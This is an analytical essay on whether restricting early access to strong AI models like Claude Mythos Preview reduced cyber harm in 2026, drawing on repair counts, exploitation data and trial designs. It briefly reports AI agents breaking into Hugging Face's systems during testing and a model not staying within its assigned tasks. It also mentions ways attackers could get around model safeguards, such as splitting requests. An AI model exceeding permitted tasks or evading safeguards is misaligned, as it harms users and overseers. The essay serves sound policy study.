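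We won't learn much about whether publishing the papers raised the risk of a man-made flu pandemic by waiting more years without one. Suppose, with invented figures, that publication raised the annual chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The probability of ten years without such a pandemic would be about 99% with publication and 99.9% without it, so a tenfold increase in risk would be almost impossible to detect. Software is easier to study partly because attacks are so common.

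### When does publishing help defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that publishing dangerous knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, and that the balance differs between fields. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, would soon discover it themselves, or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication leads many more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

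Most of these points favour disclosing software flaws. Attackers may find a flaw on their own, a vendor can usually remove it completely, and an update can reach millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about disclosure from computer security without checking whether the same conditions held. Many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions instead of mistakes in code, and no update can stop people from believing a forged voice or a fake public comment. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended that AI researchers also learn from other fields, where publication may favour attackers.

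Their warning fits GPT-2, whose likely victims were readers, better than Mythos Preview, which threatened software that vendors can repair. But a patch fixes only one flaw, and the model can still be used to look for others. A disclosure deadline also puts pressure on a particular vendor, whereas no single organisation is responsible for preparing the world for a new model. The software studies are therefore a better guide to how quickly people repair the flaws they are told about than to whether a developer should delay a model.

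### What made the effects measurable?

| | Software flaws | Uranium research | Bird flu papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Thousands | A few withheld results | Two papers |
| Variation in timing | Some finders publish at once, others wait | Paris published in 1939, New York withheld its graphite result in 1940 | Delays of similar length |
| Recorded harm | Attempted attacks, but rarely losses | No German bomb | None known |
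| View of the adversary | Decoys and alarms | Captured reports | None |

Economists needed differences in the timing of disclosure as well as a large number of flaws. If every finder had waited exactly 90 days, economists would have had thousands of cases and nothing to compare them with. Project Zero's shorter deadlines will create new variation in timing, but attackers' tools will probably improve over the same period, so a simple comparison of the years before and after the change would mix the two effects.

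The software studies could measure attacks but couldn't establish which policy was better, because records of harm were the weakest part of the evidence. For uranium, historians could partly make up for the lack of cases by reading what the other side had known and decided. Bothe's report shows that the Germans had a wrong figure for graphite, but not what they would have done with the right one. Historians still disagree about that, even with the documents available.

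## What have the restricted releases of 2026 shown?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. These organisations and others that joined later found more than 100,000 flaws, but publicly reported repairs cover only a small share of them. Attackers exploited only slightly more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, though nobody knows how many they would have exploited if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. OpenAI also restricted its strongest models that year, and the United States government began to influence who could use such models and when.

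### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it claimed that such models could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, some perhaps with less care, so it wanted defenders to start first.

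Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 others that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more were to join from June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools. The programme therefore relied on suppliers to pass repairs on to their customers. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a small clinic gets the update without using Mythos, but it gets no such help with software written only for it.

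On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass some questions to a weaker model. Anthropic had said that the hard part was to block attackers without also blocking legitimate security work. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were almost ready on 2 June or whether Anthropic settled for less precise ones than it had hoped for.

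### Many flaws, few repairs

Anthropic used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. An outside security firm usually checks that each possible flaw is real and writes a report, which the program's maintainers must read before they write a repair.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
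| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752, all rated serious by the model | 6,376, of any severity |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

In May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as serious, and the reviewers took their 1,752 from that group. The 90.6% doesn't cover the other 21,267 candidates, most of which the model had rated as less serious. The reviewers agreed that a flaw was serious in 1,094 cases (62.4%), less often than they agreed that it was real. By Anthropic's count, it had reported 530 serious flaws by then, and maintainers had repaired 75 of them. The corresponding totals in the table, 1,596 and 97, include less serious flaws too. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, copied those totals from Anthropic's dashboard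 that month.

Anthropic (2026) also sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports by November directly to maintainers, without a check by an outside firm, and these may include false alarms.

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before publication, some had probably repaired flaws without announcing it, and many had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

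The first reason no longer applies, because every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by the end of August. Even if all 629 repairs counted in November were of those 1,596 early reports, about three-fifths of the early reports would still have had no known repair after more than five months. The real share is probably higher, since maintainers must have repaired some of the later reports too, although unannounced repairs and duplicate reports make the estimate rough. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic was still holding serious reports in November that had passed its 90-day deadline.

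Organisations that could repair their own code did better. Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a service that searches a company's code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it to repair over 2,100 flaws, more than three times the number of open-source repairs that Anthropic had counted by November. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so some of the most productive repair work that spring didn't depend on early access to Mythos.

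The partners' results are much larger but harder to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software, and over 33,000 of the combined total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the partner figures came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 fixes.

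That comes to about 7% of the flaws, but the true share could well be twice as high. Fewer than half of the partners in the survey disclosed how many flaws they had repaired, according to Todd (2026) in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the full impact to be at least five times larger than the survey suggests. There were about 200 partners by June and 33 replied, so Anthropic's estimate is roughly what we would get if the others did about as well. But partners with impressive results may have been more eager to reply.

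Anthropic seems to have expected finding flaws to be the expensive part. At launch it committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, compared with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It has since shifted its support towards repairs. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund that Anthropic set up in August to help open-source developers repair flaws. The fund also consists of credits for using Claude, which can draft a repair but can't take responsibility for it as a maintainer does.

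### What would the repairs have prevented?

These counts are process measures. They show that defenders used the head start, but a repair prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have exploited the flaw, nobody else would have repaired it in time, and the people at risk install the repair. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a released repair may not be widely installed.

The 629 open-source repairs show how much depends on the first condition. In the first half of 2026, attackers began to exploit about 1.4 flaws for every 100 published. At that rate, they would have exploited about 9 of the 629. But Mythos was restricted during that period. If everyone had been able to use it, attackers might have exploited one flaw in ten, or about 63 of the 629, and the same repairs would have prevented seven times as many attacks. The harm prevented would also depend on which flaws were exploited,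 because a single flaw in a program that banks use could do more damage than all the others together.

The second condition is also uncertain, because other people were finding some of the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, noticed several cases where maintainers seemed to have released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw. In one, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

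If other defenders would soon have found a flaw, Glasswing deserves less credit for the repair. But attackers can find such a flaw too, which makes a quick repair more valuable.

Anthropic gives one example of harm that a partner avoided. Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. An example of avoided harm is more relevant here than a count of repairs. It is still weak evidence for restricting the model, because the bank could have used Mythos the same way after a full release, and its staff might have caught the fraud without it.

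### Did attackers exploit more flaws?

VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 additions to the list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45% over the same period, so the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, about half its peak in late 2023. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws that researchers had found with AI than other flaws. They had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that Garrity could identify.

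These figures count against the idea that AI had already brought a wave of new attacks by June. They are weaker evidence about staged release. More than half of the period they cover came before the announcement of Mythos Preview, and attackers often take months to exploit a flaw after it is published. Most importantly, the public did not have Mythos, so the figures don't support Marcus's inference that the danger was hype.

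One of Garrity's figures looks more worrying. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that someone had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Attackers may have become faster, perhaps with help from AI, but the median can also fall just because they have many more new flaws to choose from. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

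Another security company, Recorded Future (2026), studied attacks and similarly concluded that most AI-assisted ones in the first half of the year extended methods attackers already used.

By November, VulnCheck had found 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Todd quotes Aviv Nahum, the head of a security company, who says that attackers choose flaws based on how easily they can reach them and what they can gain. Many of the flaws Anthropic found may have offered attackers little. Repairs may also have come in time to prevent attacks, but the number of exploited flaws would look the same in either case.

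### How long did the head start last?

The answer depends on what a rival model has to do before we say that it has caught up.

| Event or estimate | Date | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 16 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Models with public weights catch up, at the rate measured in July | August to November 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
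| Many other companies catch up, on Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

The earliest date comes from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. It runs two simulations in which a model must carry out a long, multi-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second to finish one of them, and that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one developer's models.

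GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, which shows that it can do the task. But with so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which is too wide a range to rank it precisely against Mythos Preview. The simulation involves breaking into a practice network, so it leaves out much of what worried Anthropic, which was that a model could find unknown flaws in software that millions of people use. AISI also measured only what the model could do, and an ordinary customer would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards as well.

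Fable 5 ended the head start only if attackers could get around its safeguards. The best public evidence on this comes from a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave it ten multi-stage attacks to plan and carry out, with five attempts at each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards that Anthropic applies to approved security testers, the model completed 34 attempts, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

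This is encouraging, but a model that got through 6% of the time could still fail all 50 attempts by chance, and a determined attacker can try thousands of times. An attacker might also split an attack into small requests that each look innocent. We can learn little about that tactic from the experiment as Help Net Security describes it.

Models with public weights are a stricter test, because nobody can enforce safeguards on them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models. The two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open models were also much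 cheaper to run, and AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare.

If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, attackers could have a downloadable equivalent between August and November 2026. This projection is based on two models, neither of which AISI was comparing with Mythos Preview alone. If Mythos was as large a leap as Anthropic says, others may take longer than usual to match it. AISI's estimate also covers performance across a range of tests, and a model could reach the same overall level while remaining worse at the rare, difficult flaws. Some Glasswing partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April, so their head start began earlier.

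The best models continue to improve in the meantime. AISI also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the best can complete tasks about a third to a half as long. Defenders with the newest model would therefore still have a better tool after attackers got something like Mythos Preview. That tool would help them find new flaws, but it wouldn't protect them from old ones they haven't yet repaired.

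That is a serious limitation for open-source software. If AISI's figure for the lag is right, the head start would have been nearly over by early November, when maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Maintainers would have longer under Anthropic's forecast, but that forecast is about many companies, and attackers need a model from only one.

### How well do the criticisms hold up?

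The computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found it odd that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. One of his readers replied that, without those details, Schneier could not rule out that Mythos was better.

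There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a large improvement on Anthropic's earlier models. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports a test on flaws in Firefox in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. Anthropic ran that test itself and didn't include its competitors' models. XBOW, a security company that tested the model independently, compared it with competitors' models on attacks against websites and called it a significant step up over all existing models.

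Schneier's claim, though, was about finding flaws, where his case is stronger. Anthropic conceded in May that many models already on sale could find large numbers of flaws, even if they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploiting them. Around the time of the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had recently gone from laughably bad to useful. Since few people had Mythos, other models had probably written most of these reports. Willison thought Anthropic's caution was warranted, but he also wanted OpenAI involved, because GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Restricting one model protects people only from abilities that other models lack, so the benefit of restricting Mythos depends mostly on how much better it was at writing attacks.

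Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about secrecy. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This makes it hard to alter a finding unnoticed. Outsiders still can't judge a flaw until its description is published. Garrity also complained in July that Anthropic had not updated the list since May, although more than 150 findings had passed their deadline. Anthropic published updates in August, October and November.

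VulnCheck returned to the subject in November with harsher figures, some of which are easy to misread. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of repaired flaws at 217, and Poireault (2026) reported the same number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. That number covers only the flaws that Anthropic's public list marks as repaired, and Anthropic doesn't identify a flaw there until its deadline has passed. Anthropic's total on the same date was 629, which outsiders can't fully check because of this delay.

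VulnCheck also cited more than 1,600 duplicates as evidence that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate on the list as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own, so the duplicates don't show that anyone else had found the flaws. They are evidence of poor bookkeeping, and they had inflated Anthropic's earlier totals.

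VulnCheck's doubts about the 94.2% accuracy rate are better founded. Anthropic counts a finding as correct if the outside firm confirms that the flaw is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it. The maintainers of curl, a program that millions of devices use to transfer data, judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service and decided that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. These reports had not gone through the outside firms, and curl is only one program, so the results don't refute the 94.2% rate. But they show how much checking the firms normally save maintainers, who have to do it themselves when Anthropic sends findings unchecked.

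Like Anthropic, VulnCheck has an interest in the outcome, because it sells advice on which few flaws deserve attention. Garrity's overall view is still moderate. He thinks these models' abilities have been overhyped compared with the evidence so far, but that giving defenders access probably helps them more than it helps attackers.

### Governments step in

At first, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. The government became involved in June, through President Trump's order on voluntary reviews and the export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 government-approved partners before releasing it generally on 9 July.

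Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners by how many people depended on their software, whereas the directive barred users by nationality. A foreign hospital that wanted to repair its systems lost access along with any foreign criminal. Barring users by nationality is a poor way to separate defenders from attackers, though it may make sense if the aim is to keep an advantage over other countries.

A sudden suspension could also, in principle, help measure a model's effect on attacks. If attackers had come to rely on Fable 5, attacks should have dropped when Anthropic took it offline. But the public had used the model for only a few days, and other strong models remained available, so even a careful study would probably have found no change.

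The United States government kept a role after the summer. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, is for people who investigate attacks and study malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access lets approved organisations simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. The highest, Specialized Access, covers systems such as power grids and air traffic, and Anthropic and the government review each applicant together. Existing Glasswing members moved to this level.

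Anthropic has not said whether or when the public will get the abilities it reserves for these users. The staged release of GPT-2 ended with the full model, and researchers could then look for misuse of it. If the public never gets Mythos's blocked abilities, nobody will be able to make even that imperfect comparison.

### Two versions of Astra

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own risk scale. OpenAI first gave access to selected organisations and planned to add paying customers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about attacking computers, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. The public therefore had a short wait to use Astra for most purposes, but OpenAI announced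 no date for allowing the dangerous ones.

The next version raised a problem that vetting users can't solve. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Vetting keeps a model away from people who would misuse it, but if the model goes beyond what its user has permitted, even an honest bank could cause harm with it by accident. Giving it to the bank before the public would only change who faced that risk first. The July incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, arose during testing, which staged release does not cover.

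## What evidence would be needed to judge a staged release?

To judge a staged release, we need to know whether the model was dangerous, whether the delay kept it from attackers, whether defenders used the time, and whether harm fell as a result. Researchers can study the danger with experiments, test rival models to see whether attackers had an alternative, and track repairs to see whether defenders used the delay. It is much harder to find out whether harm fell, because researchers would have to compare the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred if the full model had been released immediately.

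Evidence against staging is easier to get than evidence for it. Staging can't have prevented much harm if the model was harmless, if attackers had an equally capable one within a week, or if defenders did nothing with their head start. But even if the model was dangerous, attackers had no comparable model during the delay, and defenders worked hard, staging may not have reduced harm, because attackers might have left the protected targets alone anyway.

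### Was the model dangerous?

A model that can write a fake invoice adds little danger if fraudsters already write good ones by hand. What matters is the added harm, or marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it. They had models with public weights in mind, but the steps work for any release. Here they are, applied to invoice fraud:

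1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. In this case, a fraudster with little money or skill emails small firms, poses as a supplier and asks for payment into a new account.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as email filters and firms that telephone a supplier before changing its bank details.
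4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the harm. Better-written emails matter only if they get more money past those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added harm. Banks might, for instance, check that the name on an account matches the supplier's.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly fraudsters would take up the model.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six didn't show that open models had added to the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

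The team also applied the steps to two dangers. They judged that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, but little risk from automated searches for software flaws. The second judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly favour attackers. Two years later, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was no longer willing to rely on those assumptions. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly, so a developer needs a new one for each model.

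Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers can compare an open release with the world as it is or with a more restricted release. The second comparison is close to the question of what staging achieves. But the framework only sets out what researchers need to find out, and it omits the benefits of a release and any dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What can an uplift trial show?

An uplift trial measures how much a model adds to people's ability to do something. Researchers assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model and compare the results. Because assignment is random, the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

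*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

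Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, this result doesn't prove that the models didn't help. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between cutting the success rate by three-quarters and multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

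The result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate, which could matter a great deal if many people tried. The team learned more from partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the people with models than without them got that far. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated the improvement at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, though they chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

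How much a model helps also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the novices were answering questions and writing code on a computer. A developer that tested only this kind of work might greatly overestimate what the same people could do in a laboratory.

To inform a decision about one new model, a trial also needs a comparison group that has the tools attackers already have. Hong's team blocked all AI models for its comparison group, so the trial measured how much the models of 2025 helped people beyond what the internet alone offered. It could not show how much the newest models helped beyond the others. To measure that, researchers would have to give one group the new model and the other group the best model already on sale.

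A developer should also decide in advance how large an effect would change its plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Amazon employees, set such a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the study, 527 people with limited training wrote attack plans for invented scenarios, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, came to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used the model to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans improved enough to count. The developers then changed the model and its filters, and reported that it passed a second test.

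This is a good example of a test that affected a release. Its main weakness is that nobody could carry out a plan, so experts had to guess whether it would work. Uplift trials also can't measure how many people want to do harm. OpenAI found with GPT-2 that a model can be quite useful for kinds of misuse that hardly anyone attempts.

### Did the delay hold, and for whom?

Some groups can find a substitute for a withheld model sooner than others. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency might steal the weights or use a comparable foreign model, while a defender with little money has neither option. A restriction could therefore delay the defender longer than the agency.

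Commey illustrates this with a mathematical model that assumes, without measurements, that sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and ordinary defenders need 1.43. Under these assumptions, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute after one year, and a defender has a 50% chance. Restriction might still be worthwhile, because a petty criminal with no other source would not yet have access.

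To measure the delay, a developer could choose tests before the release and have an outside body run them on every new rival model, both with its safeguards in place and with the tricks people use to get around them. The UK's AI Security Institute already makes similar comparisons, but these tests would have to cover the specific ability the developer is holding back. The results should include a separate date for each group of attackers, since fraudsters may need a year to get a model that a government can copy in two months.

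### Was the time used?

A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Commey treats the defenders' and attackers' times as random, with a constant chance of success per day. If defenders finish at an average rate of *μ* per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ*, and the public gets the model after *τ* years, the probability that defenders finish in time is

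*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

Suppose defenders need six months on average (*μ* = 2) and attackers need 1.05 years (*λ* = 0.95).

| Defenders' average time | Public release | Chance that defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | After 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | After 6 months | 52% |
| 6 months | Never | 68% |
| 3 months | After 6 months | 74% |

On these figures, helping defenders work twice as fast achieves more than never releasing the model. The most useful records are therefore the dates when people installed fixes, since counts of flaws found or fixes written don't show whether anyone was protected in time.

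*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that had none. Relative to the others, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, mainly because attackers had exploited a smaller share by the day of disclosure.

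Mosk concludes that defenders found and repaired more flaws before attackers could use them. That is a reasonable reading, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses many more flaws and attackers carry on as before, the share they exploit will fall without any reduction in attacks.

The study also measures the effect of having Mythos, which is different from the effect of keeping it from the public. If Mythos had been fully released immediately, the American firms would still have had it, but so would their attackers.

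### Why not just count incidents?

To find out whether staged release reduced harm, researchers could compare the number of incidents after staged and immediate releases. Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often they happen.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases that reach each filter passed it, only 1 in 64 would enter the database. If press coverage raised that share to 60% at every filter, about 1 in 21 would, and the count would triple without any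 change in harm.

A developer that announces a dangerous model attracts this sort of attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also notes that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If developers staged their releases in the early years and later stopped, the databases could make staging look harmful only because incidents got more coverage in those years.

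Even perfect records would leave too few releases to compare. Let *a* be the average number of incidents after an immediate release and *b* the average after a staged one. If incidents happen independently of each other, researchers need about

7.84 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

releases in each group. The 7.84 is 2.8 squared. When the true difference is 2.8 times the typical error due to chance, a study has an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance.

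If staging cuts the average from 0.1 incidents per release to 0.05, the formula gives about 470 releases in each group. If it cuts the average from 2 to 1, about 24 are enough. In both cases, researchers need to observe about 70 incidents in total, which takes many more releases when the harm is rare. If observers notice only half the incidents, the first case requires about 940 releases in each group instead of 470. If staging cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 releases to 1 in 2,000, each group would need about 47,000 releases.

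No developer will make hundreds of comparable releases. Even if the whole industry made 50 a year and staged half of them, it would take 19 years to reach 470 in each group, and by then the early models would have little in common with the later ones. The formula is also valid only if releases are staged at random, whereas developers tend to stage the models that worry them most. And it counts every incident equally, although one attack on a power grid could do more harm than a thousand frauds.

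### Drawing lots for early access

A developer makes few releases, but it can give hundreds of organisations early access to a single one. If more qualified organisations apply than it can take at first, it could draw lots to decide which ones get the model early. The others would get it on the day of the public release. Researchers would then compare how many break-ins each group suffered after that day.

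The organisations that have to wait are a useful comparison group because they would get no head start on attackers who have the model, much like everyone after an immediate full release. If 10% of them suffered a break-in, compared with 5% of those with early access, about 470 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. That number is realistic, since Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations need such tools.

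Organisations that wait for access aren't in exactly the same position as they would be under an immediate release, because they have had months of warning and attackers have had months to prepare. Organisations that apply are also probably more careful than those that don't. Some victims hide break-ins, so all participants would have to agree to report them. Few people would accept a lottery for a power grid or an air traffic system, so the developer would have to admit such applicants at once and leave them out of the comparison.

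Lots also can't help when what happens to one group affects the other.

| What spills over | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| A supplier with early access repairs software that both groups use | Staging looks less useful than it is |
| Outside researchers turn to the code of firms without early access | Staging looks less useful than it is |
| Attackers give up on prepared targets and choose unprepared ones | Staging looks more useful than it is |
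| Propaganda or an infectious disease spreads from one group to the other | The difference between the groups shrinks or disappears |

Mosk found a spillover of this kind. Outside researchers who sell their findings reported about half as many flaws in the code of firms with Mythos, and more in the code of other firms. Those other firms may have become safer because of Glasswing without using the model.

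### Comparing regions and sectors

A developer could also vary when the public gets the model. It might open the service in some countries three months before others, or admit water companies in spring and hospitals in autumn. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), many releases already have such steps, including availability in certain jurisdictions.

Comparing countries with and without the model could work for harms that occur in the user's own country, such as fake comments on a local planning decision or telephone fraud in a language that few people speak elsewhere. It would fail for attacks on computers, because a criminal in a country with the model can attack a bank in a country without it. It would also fail for published weights, which anyone can copy across a border within minutes.

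Regions and sectors also differ in other ways, and conditions change over time regardless of any release, so these comparisons can be badly misleading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) estimated how new models had affected programmers' output at a company, then repeated the calculation for August 2025, when no model came out. The estimated effect was as large as for the real releases. Comparisons of harm before and after a release need the same check on dates without a release. If those dates also show an effect, the method is picking up some other trend.

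### Can forecasts fill the gap?

Before deciding how to release a model, a developer could ask a panel of forecasters how much harm they expect after an immediate release and how much after a staged one. The difference would be their estimate of staging's effect. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the Delphi technique, a common method in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

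Forecasts made beforehand at least stop people from claiming afterwards that they knew what would happen. But if a panel forecasts the results of both a staged release and the alternative, only one forecast can be checked, because only one of the releases takes place. The panel might be good at predicting the results of staged releases and poor at predicting those of the alternative. When a developer finds the choice very close, it could choose at random and gradually collect results for both kinds of forecast.

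Experts can be very wrong about the result of even a simple experiment. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks. In the trial, 6.6% of people without models and 5.2% of people with them did so.

Other researchers estimate what would have happened under a different release plan. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which defenders race to repair flaws while attackers race to exploit them, and a developer decides when each side gets a new model. It estimates that giving Mythos Preview to defenders first would reduce the frequency of attacks by about 23%, compared with giving it to everyone at once.

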